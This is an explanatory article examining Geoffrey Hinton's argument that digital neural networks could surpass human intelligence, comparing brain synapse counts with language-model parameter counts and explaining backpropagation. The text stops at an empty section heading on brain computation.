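# Could digital neural networks surpass human intelligence? The argument from connection counts and learning speed

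## What is the argument from connections and learning speed?

The argument from connections and learning speed is a reason to think that digital neural networks, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could become more intelligent than people. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who had worked on such networks for about fifty years, gave it in an interview with Will Douglas Heaven that MIT Technology Review published on 2 May 2023. Hinton said that the human brain has 100 trillion connections, while large language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, have "a trillion at most". Yet he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "knows hundreds of times more than any one person does". He inferred that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us" (quoted by the blogger GAI.T, a.k.a. Chonkko, 2023, in *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton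 Leaving Google (MIT Technology Review)*). A learning algorithm is a network's procedure for changing its connections in response to experience.

The other half of the argument concerns learning speed. Artificial networks were considered slow learners because training one takes enormous amounts of data and energy. Hinton replied that a fair comparison is between a person and a model that has already been trained. Such a model can learn a new task from a few examples, which researchers call few-shot learning, and compared with it "the human's edge vanishes". Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, compared the trained model to a professional physicist, who can absorb new experimental findings much faster than a high-school student.

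Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The brain has about 100 times as many connections as the largest language models.
2. Those models nevertheless know far more than any one person.
3. Their learning algorithm may therefore be better than the brain's, since it gets more knowledge into fewer connections.
4. People's apparent advantage in speed of learning disappears when the rival is an already trained model.
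5. Copies of one digital network can each learn something different and pool the results, which people cannot do.
6. Digital networks could therefore surpass human intelligence.

Hinton was tentative about the third step. He said "maybe" in the interview, and when he repeated the comparison that autumn on the American television programme 60 Minutes, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, he said the model's greater knowledge "suggests" a better way of getting knowledge into connections. He was bolder by November. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a talk at MIT, calls large-scale digital computation "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than the biological kind. His estimate of the knowledge gap had also grown, from hundreds of times to "thousands of times more than any one person". He gave no measurement for either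 figure, and both are best read as "a great deal more". He has not retreated since, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports his prediction that AI will overtake human intelligence within his lifetime.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton told an interviewer, in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, that for forty-nine of his fifty years in the field he had thought "brains were better". That belief suggested a research strategy of improving artificial networks by making them more like the brain. The evidence at the time supported his view. An older profile in Times Higher Education reported that existing algorithms would need millions of years to learn what a child learns in its first year.

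Hinton was still following the strategy in his last years at Google. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that he wanted chips that would hold what they had learned in their own physical properties, as a brain does. Such a chip might run on thirty watts, while current systems draw a megawatt. But nobody could copy one chip's knowledge to another, so every machine "would have to go to school" and its knowledge would die with it. Hinton called this mortal computing.

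Then, over February 2023, he had what TIME calls a "slow eureka moment". He came to think that the digital networks he had regarded as poor imitations of the brain might already be better than it, only smaller. Part of the reason was that a digital network, unlike a brain, can transfer its knowledge to another machine, an ability that mortal computing would have given up.

The reversal drew attention because of who Hinton was and how he made it. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, as Callaway (2026) notes in *Geoffrey Hinton*. He also left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In *Careful what you wish for*, the columnist Naughton (2023) wrote that calling this big news "would be an epic understatement". None of that makes the steps of his argument any truer, and not all of his peers accepted them.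 Yann LeCun, a former collaborator who shared the Turing Award with him and was then leading AI research at Meta, agreed in the same MIT Technology Review article that machines will become smarter than people in every domain. But LeCun also told Rothman that any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours of practice, while self-driving cars had needed mapped cities, hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training. So one can accept the conclusion and still doubt the claim about learning speed.

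### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a brain cell that receives signals from other cells and, when those signals are strong enough, sends out its own. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. Hamilton gives the usual figures for the human brain of roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Synapses change in strength as a person learns. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a simple rule for how they change, often shortened to "neurons that fire together wire together".

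An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each number it receives by another number, called a parameter, then adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the parameters, and each one plays a role similar to the strength of a synapse. Hinton's comparison depends on loosely calling both parameters and synapses "connections", but they differ physically. A computer stores parameters as a list of numbers that anyone with access can copy, whereas the strength of a synapse is a property of living tissue.

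Connections of either kind don't each hold one fact. Hinton and his colleagues James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued that a network spreads its knowledge over many connections, which related ideas share. In Rothman's example, someone who hears that chimpanzees like onions will guess that gorillas do too. Because knowledge is spread out this way, nobody can work out how much a network knows by counting its connections. The count limits how much the network can store, but how close the network comes to that limit depends on how it learned and from what.

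A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts its parameters slightly. It repeats this over a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train the model further, a stage called fine-tuning when it serves a narrower purpose. People can later teach the model something new by fine-tuning it again, which changes the parameters, or by putting instructions and examples in its input, which does not. Researchers call the second method in-context learning. It includes few-shot learning, in which the model learns from examples in the input, and the model retains nothing from it once the input is gone.

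Neural networks grew much larger over Hinton's career. His small language model of 1985 had around 1,000 parameters and learned from 100 examples, according to R&D World. Models of the 2020s have billions or trillions of parameters.

### How backpropagation works

Hinton suspects that backpropagation is a better learning algorithm than the brain's. It computes, for all of a network's parameters at once, which way to change each one to reduce the network's error. Rothman compares it to a jury that has reached a wrong verdict. The jurors work out which of them did most to mislead the group, those jurors work out who misinformed them, and so on, until everyone knows whom to trust a little less.

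A network with three parameters is enough to show the arithmetic. It has two inputs, one artificial neuron in the middle and one output. Parameter *a* multiplies the first input, *b* multiplies the second, and the neuron adds the results. Parameter *c* multiplies that sum to give the output. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the correct output is 3, and the parameters start at *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 2.

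In the forward pass, the middle neuron takes the value 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the network's output is 2 × 1 = 2, which is 1 below the target of 3. A common measure of error is half the square of this gap, here ½ × (2 − 3)² = 0.5.

The backward pass finds a slope for each parameter, meaning the rate at which the error changes as that parameter rises. It starts at the output, where the slope is simply the output minus the correct answer, 2 − 3 = −1. The minus sign means that raising the output would lower the error. From there the calculation moves back one connection at a time:

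- The slope for *c* is the output's slope times the value that *c* multiplied: −1 × 1 = −1.
- The slope for the middle neuron is the output's slope times *c*: −1 × 2 = −2.
- The slope for *a* is the middle neuron's slope times the first input: −2 × 1 = −2.
- The slope for *b* is the middle neuron's slope times the second input: −2 × 2 = −4.

Each parameter then moves a small distance against its slope. With a step size of 0.02, the changes are these:

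| Parameter | Before | Slope | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | −2 | 0.54 |
| *b* | 0.25 | −4 | 0.33 |
| *c* | 2.00 | −1 | 2.02 |

The middle neuron now has the value 0.54 + 0.66 = 1.2 and the output is about 2.42. The error has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.17, and a second round reduces it to about 0.05. The step has to be small, because a step size of 0.1 would have raised the output to 4.2 and the error to 0.72.

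A cruder way to find the same slopes is to change one parameter at a time and run the network again. Raising *b* alone from 0.25 to 0.26, for example, lowers the error from 0.5 to about 0.461, a slope of roughly −3.9. This takes a separate run for every parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need a trillion runs to make a single correction. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one pass forward and one pass back. The backward pass works the same way in a language model, which outputs a probability for every possible next token and has a large error when it gave a low probability to the token that followed.

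Hinton, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams brought backpropagation wide attention with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, but they wrote that it was not "a plausible model of learning in brains". The difficulty, as Rothman puts it, is that a brain cannot rewind the tape to audit its past performance. The third step of the argument is therefore odd, because it ranks a procedure that engineers can write down in full against one that nobody has yet identified. Hinton is more careful in his November abstract, where he says that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure "yet found for analog hardware". This compares backpropagation only with methods people have invented, which may not include the brain's own.

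### Knowledge, skill, learning ability and intelligence

The six steps involve different qualities. Knowledge is what someone can recall and use, such as the dosage of a drug or the rules of Spanish grammar. Skill is the ability to do something well, such as driving or proving a theorem. Learning ability is how much knowledge or skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Intelligence has no agreed definition, but most uses of the word cover the ability to cope with a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones.

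These do not always go together. A person may know thousands of chess openings and play badly, or learn languages with ease and know only one. Hamilton's physicist is a harder case for the argument. The physicist and the student have the same kind of brain and presumably the same learning algorithm, and the physicist learns new results faster mainly because of what she already knows. Fast learning in a trained model could have the same explanation. If so, the fourth step removes an objection to the claim that models learn well, but it gives little support to the claim that their algorithm is better.

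Hinton's second step is about knowledge, the third and fourth are about learning ability, and the sixth is about intelligence, so each change of subject needs a separate justification.

### What would test each step

The ratio of 100 to 1 depends on estimates of synapses from brain tissue and on parameter counts from the companies that build the models, which do not always publish them. It also requires a reason to count one synapse as equal to one parameter. The brain's lead in size is larger than the ratio suggests if a synapse does the work of many parameters, but if much of the brain is used for breathing and balance, the part comparable to a language model is smaller.

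The obvious way to test the claim that models know far more than people is to ask both the same questions on a wide range of subjects. The result depends a good deal on which questions are chosen. Questions from examinations and encyclopedias favour a model trained on those sources, and they leave out most of what a person knows about a home town, a trade or a family.

The inference to a better learning algorithm is harder to test because it requires holding experience constant. A student who has read a thousand books will know more than one who has read ten, whichever of them learns better. In his abstract, Hinton attributes the models' vast knowledge to thousands of copies that study different data at once and combine what they learn. If so, the models know more than people at least partly because they have had more experience. A good test would give an artificial network about as much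 experience as a person gets and compare the results.

Learning speed after training is the easiest step of the argument to test in a laboratory. Researchers can give people and a trained model the same new task with the same examples, and count how many each needs to reach a given score. The task has to be new to the model as well as to the people, or the test measures memory rather than learning. It also matters whether the learner can still do the task a week later and, when copies of a model pool what they learn, whether the combined network keeps what each copy learned.

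The conclusion is only that digital networks *could* surpass people, and no single result can refute that. It becomes testable when someone specifies tasks and dates. TIME came close in its profile of Hinton, where it estimated that, at the rate models were then growing, one could have 100 trillion connections, as many as the brain, in less than five years. If Hinton is right about the learning algorithm, a network of that size should considerably surpass a person.

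## How many connections do a brain and a large network have?

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, so Hinton's figure of 100 trillion is an estimate. Some published figures are ten times as high. Many such estimates come from multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron.

### How researchers count neurons

One way to estimate the number of neurons is stereology, in which researchers cut brain tissue into thin sections, count the cells inside small boxes of known volume at many places, and multiply the density by the region's volume. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives figures for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, on which language, perception and planning largely depend. In men, its frontal lobe has about 36.7 million neurons per cubic centimetre and a volume of 213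 cubic centimetres, which makes 7.8 billion neurons. Across 94 Danes, the whole neocortex averaged 23 billion neurons in men and 19 billion in women, and individuals ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion.

The other method, the isotropic fractionator, turns the brain into a liquid. Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026) describes the steps. Researchers grind up each part of the brain in a detergent that dissolves the outer membranes of cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and stir until the nuclei are evenly spread. They count the nuclei in a small sample and scale up to the full volume. They then use an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons to tell which nuclei belong to neurons. Mixing the nuclei evenly avoids a problem with stereology, which is that the density of neurons varies greatly from place to place. One weakness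 of the method is that some types of neuron lack the protein, as *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out.

In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues reported that the brains of four men, measured with the fractionator, had an average of 86 billion neurons. Their result replaced the traditional figure of 100 billion, which had no clear source. Earlier estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981.

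The 2009 paper covered four brains and gave the average count, the spread, the lowest and the highest. From these, Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, worked out the individual counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the male average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Goriely could find only one other such study, which used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion. Differences in brain weight, sex and age don't clearly account for the gap between the two studies, and Goriely raised the possibility that one or both contain unnoticed systematic errors.

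Lent (2025), whose group had counted the neurons in the women's brains, defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, but stressed how difficult post-mortem research on human brains is and recommended using the number with caution. According to Darwinian Conservatism, Christopher von Bartheld conceded in a second reply that no two brains have the same count, but argued that rough estimates are still worth having. "Around 86 billion" fairly summarizes the evidence about men if "around" allows for 13 billion either way, but it is too high for the only women measured by this method.

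The two methods also give different counts for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The stereological estimate is 109 billion neurons of a single type, while Azevedo and colleagues estimated 69 billion neurons of all types. This difference matters less for Hinton's comparison than it might seem, because most cerebellar neurons have very few synapses.

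### Why 86 billion times 10,000 misleads

Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, credits the figure of 100 trillion synapses to a standard neuroscience textbook by Eric Kandel and colleagues. The textbook also gives 100 billion neurons, which works out to an average of 1,000 synapses per neuron. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) still pairs 100 trillion synapses with the newer count of 86 billion neurons. Aberlin, in *Special Delivery*, gives the same number of neurons but a quadrillion synapses, ten times as many.

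Many sources put the number of synapses on a neuron at about 10,000, which is reasonable for the neocortex but too high for most of the brain's neurons. Applying it to all 86 billion neurons gives 860 trillion synapses, or nearly a quadrillion. Only about 16 billion of those neurons are in the cerebral cortex, most of which is neocortex. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of these are granule cells, which are tiny. *Convergence of pontine and proprioceptive streams onto multimodal cerebellar granule cells* describes them as having four branches on average, each of which receives one large excitatory input. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* gives four or five such inputs for the human cell.

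The cerebellum's main synapses are therefore few enough to add up, counting each one at the cell that receives the signal:

- Granule cells: 69 billion cells × 5 inputs ≈ 0.35 trillion synapses.
- Purkinje cells, the large neurons to which granule cells send their signals: 15 to 28 million cells × 100,000 inputs ≈ 1.5 to 2.8 trillion synapses. The figure of 100,000 comes from *New roles for the cerebellum in health and disease*.

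Other cerebellar cells and inhibitory inputs add to this, but the total is probably still only a few trillion. Assuming 10,000 synapses per neuron would give 690 trillion. Nowinski makes this mistake too, by applying the same average to every part of the brain.

One could leave the cerebellum out of the comparison, since a language model has no body to move. This would remove about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but hardly any of its synapses. Almost all of the brain's lead over language models in number of connections comes from the cerebral cortex.

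### Counting synapses under the microscope

A better estimate starts from synapses that researchers have counted directly. Synapses in dense tissue are too small to count reliably with an ordinary light microscope, so researchers use electron microscopes. Cano-Astorga, Merchan-Perez and DeFelipe (2026), in *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain*, used an ion beam to shave 20 nanometres at a time off a block of tissue and photographed each new surface. An expert then searched the stack of images for synapses, which are marked by two dark patches facing each other and a cluster of tiny signal-carrying sacs on the sending side. To avoid overcounting at the edges of the block, the researchers included synapses that touched three of its faces and excluded those that touched the other three. They also corrected for how much the tissue shrank during preparation. Each stack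 took about twelve hours to photograph and covered about 450 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube less than 8 micrometres wide.

In 2024 Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, a team from Harvard and Google, published a reconstruction more than two million times as large in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. It covered 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal lobe tissue that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut the sample into 5,019 sections, photographed them and trained software to find the synapses in 1.4 petabytes of images. The software found 149.9 million. People checked a selection and found that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. After correcting for these errors and for misclassified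 synapses, the team estimated a total of about 153 million.

That is about 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The lobe volumes that Walløe and colleagues report add up to a neocortex of 514,000 cubic millimetres in men and 437,000 in women. If the whole neocortex had the same synapse density as this one sample, it would have 75 trillion synapses in men and 64 trillion in women.

Other measurements give much higher totals. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, used 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout their simulation of the cortex. Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, measured 410 million in the entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory. Cano-Astorga and colleagues report between 580 and 770 million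 in five epilepsy patients whose tissue had none of the starchy deposits they were studying.

| Source of the density | Synapses per mm³ (millions) | Women's neocortex (trillions) | Men's neocortex (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 146 | 64 | 75 |
| Plaza-Alonso and colleagues | 410 | 179 | 211 |
| Pronold and colleagues | 660 | 288 | 339 |
| Cano-Astorga and colleagues | 580–770 | 253–336 | 298–396 |

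The lowest and highest densities differ by a factor of five, although both come from the middle of the temporal lobe in people with epilepsy. This is partly because the studies counted in different places. The Harvard–Google block runs through all six layers of the cortex and into the white matter below, which is mostly long-distance fibres and has few synapses. It also includes cell bodies and blood vessels. Cano-Astorga and colleagues sampled only the tissue between cell bodies and vessels, and only in the third layer, where Shapson-Coe and colleagues found excitatory synapses especially dense. In the entorhinal cortex, the tissue between cell bodies and vessels makes up 86% to 96% of the volume, so the higher totals in the table are probably about a tenth too high.

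White matter cannot explain the whole gap. Even if it filled a third of the block, the rest would have only about 220 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Illness may explain some of the gap. Cano-Astorga and colleagues found only 330 to 410 million in three patients who did have the deposits, and some neurons were missing too. The Harvard–Google sample looked normal under a light microscope, but the team could not rule out subtler effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment. Its neurons were also about a third sparser than earlier work had found in human temporal cortex, though the white matter must account for some of that. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues argue for taking many small samples from several people instead of one large one, because people differ so much. Using a large block, however, avoids picking a favourable spot.

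Dividing synapses by neurons avoids the problem of volume, because white matter has few of either and hardly affects the result. The Harvard–Google block had 16,087 neurons and about 9,500 synapses per neuron. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies of the cerebral cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Multiplying each by 9,500 gives 97, 157 and 200 trillion synapses. Nowinski cites an older estimate of 150 trillion for the neocortex, which is close to the middle figure. Nowinski also cites a count of nearly 30,000 synapses per neuron, which would mean about 470 trillion in a cortex of 16 billion neurons, but that count covered only 158 neurons.

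The rest of the brain adds comparatively few synapses. The brainstem and other deep structures have about 700 million neurons, which would have 7 trillion synapses at 10,000 each, and the cerebellum adds a few trillion more. A defensible range for the whole brain is therefore about 100 to 400 trillion synapses. Hinton's figure of 100 trillion is at the bottom of that range, and the evidence does not support a quadrillion.

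The number of connected pairs of neurons is smaller than the number of synapses, because one neuron may form several synapses on another. When Shapson-Coe and colleagues traced one neuron's output fibre by hand, 72% of its 397 partners received a single synapse from it, but one received 53. Counting connected pairs instead of synapses would lower the brain's total somewhat without changing its order of magnitude.

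### Counting a transformer's parameters

Anyone who knows a language model's design can count its parameters exactly. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of this list is the model's width. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth.

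Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens in the text. In the standard design, it has four tables of parameters, each with *d* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the model's width, for a total of 4*d*² parameters. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. One of its tables expands the token's list of *d* numbers to four times its length and another shrinks it back, which takes 8*d*² parameters. A layer therefore has about 12*d*² parameters, and a model with *L* layers has about 12*Ld*², plus a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The number of parameters in the layers grows in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width.

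GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has a width of 12,288 and a depth of 96:

- One layer: 12 × 12,288² ≈ 1.81 billion parameters.
- All 96 layers: 96 × 1.81 billion ≈ 173.9 billion.
- The vocabulary table: 50,257 tokens × 12,288 ≈ 0.6 billion.

The sum is about 174.5 billion. Some small items, such as a table that marks each token's position in the text, bring it to 174.6 billion, which OpenAI rounds to 175 billion.

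### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token, but many later models use only some of theirs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. The parameters a model uses for a given token are called its active parameters.

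Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 before its K3 family, has about 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Of its 61 layers, 60 have 384 experts each, plus one more expert that processes every token. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 (the model's width) by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters, so all the experts together have 385 × 44 million × 60 ≈ 1.02 trillion. A token passes through only nine experts per layer, which together have 9 × 44 million × 60 ≈ 24 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts account for the rest of both totals.

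| Model | Developer | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 | 175 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 405 | 405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 671 | 37 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 1,040 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 2025 | 675 | 41 |

All of these except GPT-3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and check the count. In October 2026, The Next Web reported the release of Mistral's next large model in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Total size grew about sixfold between GPT-3 and the trillion-parameter open models, while the number of parameters used for each token fell in the mixture-of-experts designs.

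Much less is known about closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size from its March 2023 technical report. That July, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In November 2025, Elon Musk said that his company xAI had based Grok 3 and Grok 4 on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. For other closed models, outsiders have to guess from clues such as price and speed, which are a poor guide to the total number of parameters because they depend heavily on how many are active.

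### Does "a trillion at most" still hold?

Hinton's ceiling was doubtful even when he gave it. Google researchers had already built a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the largest of their Switch Transformers, in 2021. GPT-4, the model whose knowledge impressed Hinton, also exceeded the ceiling if SemiAnalysis was right. As of late 2026, a trillion parameters is an ordinary size for a large open model, and Musk's figures for closed models are several times higher.

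The ratio depends on which model one chooses. With 100 to 400 trillion synapses in the brain, it comes out as follows:

| Size of network | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion (large open models) | 100 to 400 |
| 1.8 trillion (GPT-4, as reported) | 56 to 222 |
| 3 trillion (Grok 4, according to Musk) | 33 to 133 |
| 6 trillion (Grok 5, as Musk announced it) | 17 to 67 |

Counting only active parameters would widen the brain's lead to more than 3,000 to 1 for Kimi K2. But the total is the right number for Hinton's argument, because he compared how much knowledge each side holds in its connections, and a mixture-of-experts model can hold knowledge in idle experts. The brain's figure of 100 to 400 trillion is also a total, which includes synapses that are silent at any given moment.

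If each synapse and each parameter counts as one connection, the brain has about 20 to 400 times as many connections as the largest language models whose size is public or reported. Hinton's ratio of 100 to 1 is well inside that range, even though both of the numbers he divided were probably too low. Whether a synapse and a parameter are equivalent units is a separate question.

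## Is a parameter comparable to a synapse?

Parameters and synapses both strengthen or weaken signals, but synapses also do other things, and parameters have advantages that synapses lack. Because of these differences, a ratio of 20 to 400 synapses per parameter understates the brain's lead in some ways and overstates it in others.

### What a synapse does besides weighting a signal

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the sending side may release a chemical that opens channels in the receiving neuron. Whether it does depends partly on chance. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a textbook in which the average probability of release at a single site ranges from under 10% to over 90%. The effect on the receiving neuron then rises and fades over some milliseconds, so two signals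 add up best when they arrive close together. A synapse that has just fired repeatedly may also be briefly weaker or stronger. A parameter in a trained language model has no such short-term behaviour.

This makes a synapse more complicated than a parameter, but not necessarily equivalent to many parameters. A parameter is a number that training can set separately from all the others. If every synapse of a certain type fades at the same rate, that rate is part of the brain's design, and counting it again for each synapse would be wrong.

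*More than MACs* (2025) lists several things that change with experience: the size of the spine (the small bump on which a synapse often sits), the release of the chemical, and the physical connections themselves. A synapse is worth several parameters if learning sets these independently, but if they mostly change together, they are different ways of setting a single strength. Larger spines tend to have stronger synapses, which suggests that these features overlap a good deal. The growth and removal of synapses more clearly favours the brain, because the pattern of connections can itself store something learned. Engineers fix a transformer's connections in advance, although training can have much the same effect as removing a parameter by setting it close to zero.

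### One neuron as a deep network

Dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals, complicate the comparison more seriously. Artificial neurons descend from the perceptron, a 1950s model, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) explains. They make only one adjustment, to the total of their inputs. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive together on one branch can trigger a local spike, so the result depends on where the inputs arrive as well as how strong they are.

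Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated this makes a neuron by training artificial networks to imitate one. The neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. It had 1,278 inputs, with one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of 639 segments of dendrite. The researchers fed it random spikes and recorded its voltage and its own spikes every millisecond. They then used backpropagation to train artificial networks to predict these outputs from the same inputs.

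As a check, they first tried this on a much simpler textbook neuron, which adds up its recent inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A single artificial neuron imitated it well. Ordinary networks failed to imitate the detailed cell, even when they were large, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. This type of network applies the same filters to successive stretches of time. When shown one millisecond with a spike and one without, the seven-layer network rated the one with the spike as more likely to contain it about 99% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in *Neuron*, gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

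The researchers then removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors let current through only if the chemical signal arrives when the voltage around the synapse is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at nearby synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. Without these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell about as well as the seven-layer network had imitated the full cell. Most of the extra depth was therefore due to NMDA receptors and the interactions they create between nearby synapses.

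Seven layers of 128 units contain 896 artificial neurons, so the result has become known as a ratio of about 1,000 artificial neurons to one biological neuron. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) still gives that figure. But Beniaguev and colleagues described their measure as an upper bound, since a much smaller network might do the same job. They released their data so that others could look for one.

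Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found several. Their ELM neuron has a small set of memory values that fade at different rates, and a small network updates these values as inputs arrive. A variant called Branch-ELM first weights each input and adds it to its neighbours on the same branch. All the models in this table predict the simulated cell's spikes about equally well:

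| Model of the simulated neuron | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | about 7,800 |
| LSTM, an older general-purpose design | 266,000 | 208 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 6 |

The number of parameters fell by a factor of more than 1,000 while the neuron stayed the same, so the original count mostly reflected the network the researchers had chosen to imitate it. Even six parameters per input may be too many for a comparison with a language model, because most of them describe how this type of cell works, not what a particular cell has learned. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed that learning changes only the first layer of their network, where the synapses are, and that the deeper layers are fixed. If so, all cells of the same type could share the deeper layers, and each synapse would again be worth about one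 parameter. It may be worth somewhat more, since Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that learning also changes the dendrites.

All of these models imitate a simulation of a rat's neuron, and a living human neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out. But the experiment gives no good reason to multiply the brain's synapse count by 1,000. A factor between one and about six fits the later results better.

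Complex neurons may still make better use of their synapses than simple ones would. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tested networks of ELM neurons on predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. For a fixed total number of parameters, networks of moderately complex neurons did better than networks with many simple neurons or a few very complex ones. When the parameter budget was quadrupled, the best design moved from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. These networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, but the results suggest that there was an evolutionary reason for neurons to become complex, and that counting synapses alone misses part of what the brain gains from them.

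### What a parameter does that a synapse cannot

A computer usually stores a parameter with 8 to 32 bits and multiplies by exactly the same value each time, whereas a synapse is noisy and most estimates put its precision at only a few bits. This favours the parameter, but by less than the bit counts suggest, because engineers can often round a trained model's parameters coarsely without making the model much worse.

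A transformer reuses the same parameters at every position in a text. Suppose an engineer built a model as physical wiring, with a separate wire for each use of a parameter. If the model used all of its trillion parameters on each token and read 1,000 tokens at once, it would need a quadrillion wires, more than the number of synapses in the brain.

The brain cannot copy a synapse's strength to another place in this way, so it needs separate synapses to detect the same edge in different parts of the visual field. The disadvantage is smaller in language, because people take in words more or less one at a time and can reuse the same synapses. Reuse still helps a language model learn, because each parameter receives corrections from every position where the model used it, and what the model learns at the start of one document also applies at the end of another.

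Those corrections are also exact, because they come from backpropagation. Nobody has observed it in an animal's brain, according to *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025). The paper's model instead uses a version of Hebb's rule, in which a synapse typically becomes 5% stronger when the receiving neuron fires just after the sending one. Such a rule depends only on activity at the two ends of the synapse, and it may leave many synapses at strengths that are of little use to the animal.

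If so, the average synapse contributes less than the average parameter. But this difference should not affect how many synapses we count as equal to one parameter. In his third step, Hinton infers that digital networks have a better learning algorithm than the brain, and discounting synapses because the brain sets them badly would already assume that conclusion.

Some synapses may also be redundant. Carlsmith describes a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. In simulations of part of this circuit, very different synapse strengths produced nearly the same rhythm. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that ordinary recordings miss them. But large artificial networks are redundant too, since engineers can often delete a good part of a trained network with little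 loss in performance. Until someone measures redundancy in both brains and artificial networks, it is a weak reason to adjust the ratio in either direction.

Some of the brain's synapses are used to run the body. Breathing and balance need few of them, but sight, touch and movement occupy large areas of the cortex. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the visual cortex alone contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and its share of synapses may be larger. Nobody knows how much of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge that a language model has. If a tenth of it did, the brain's lead in relevant connections would be a tenth of its lead in the raw count.

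### How much computation the brain does

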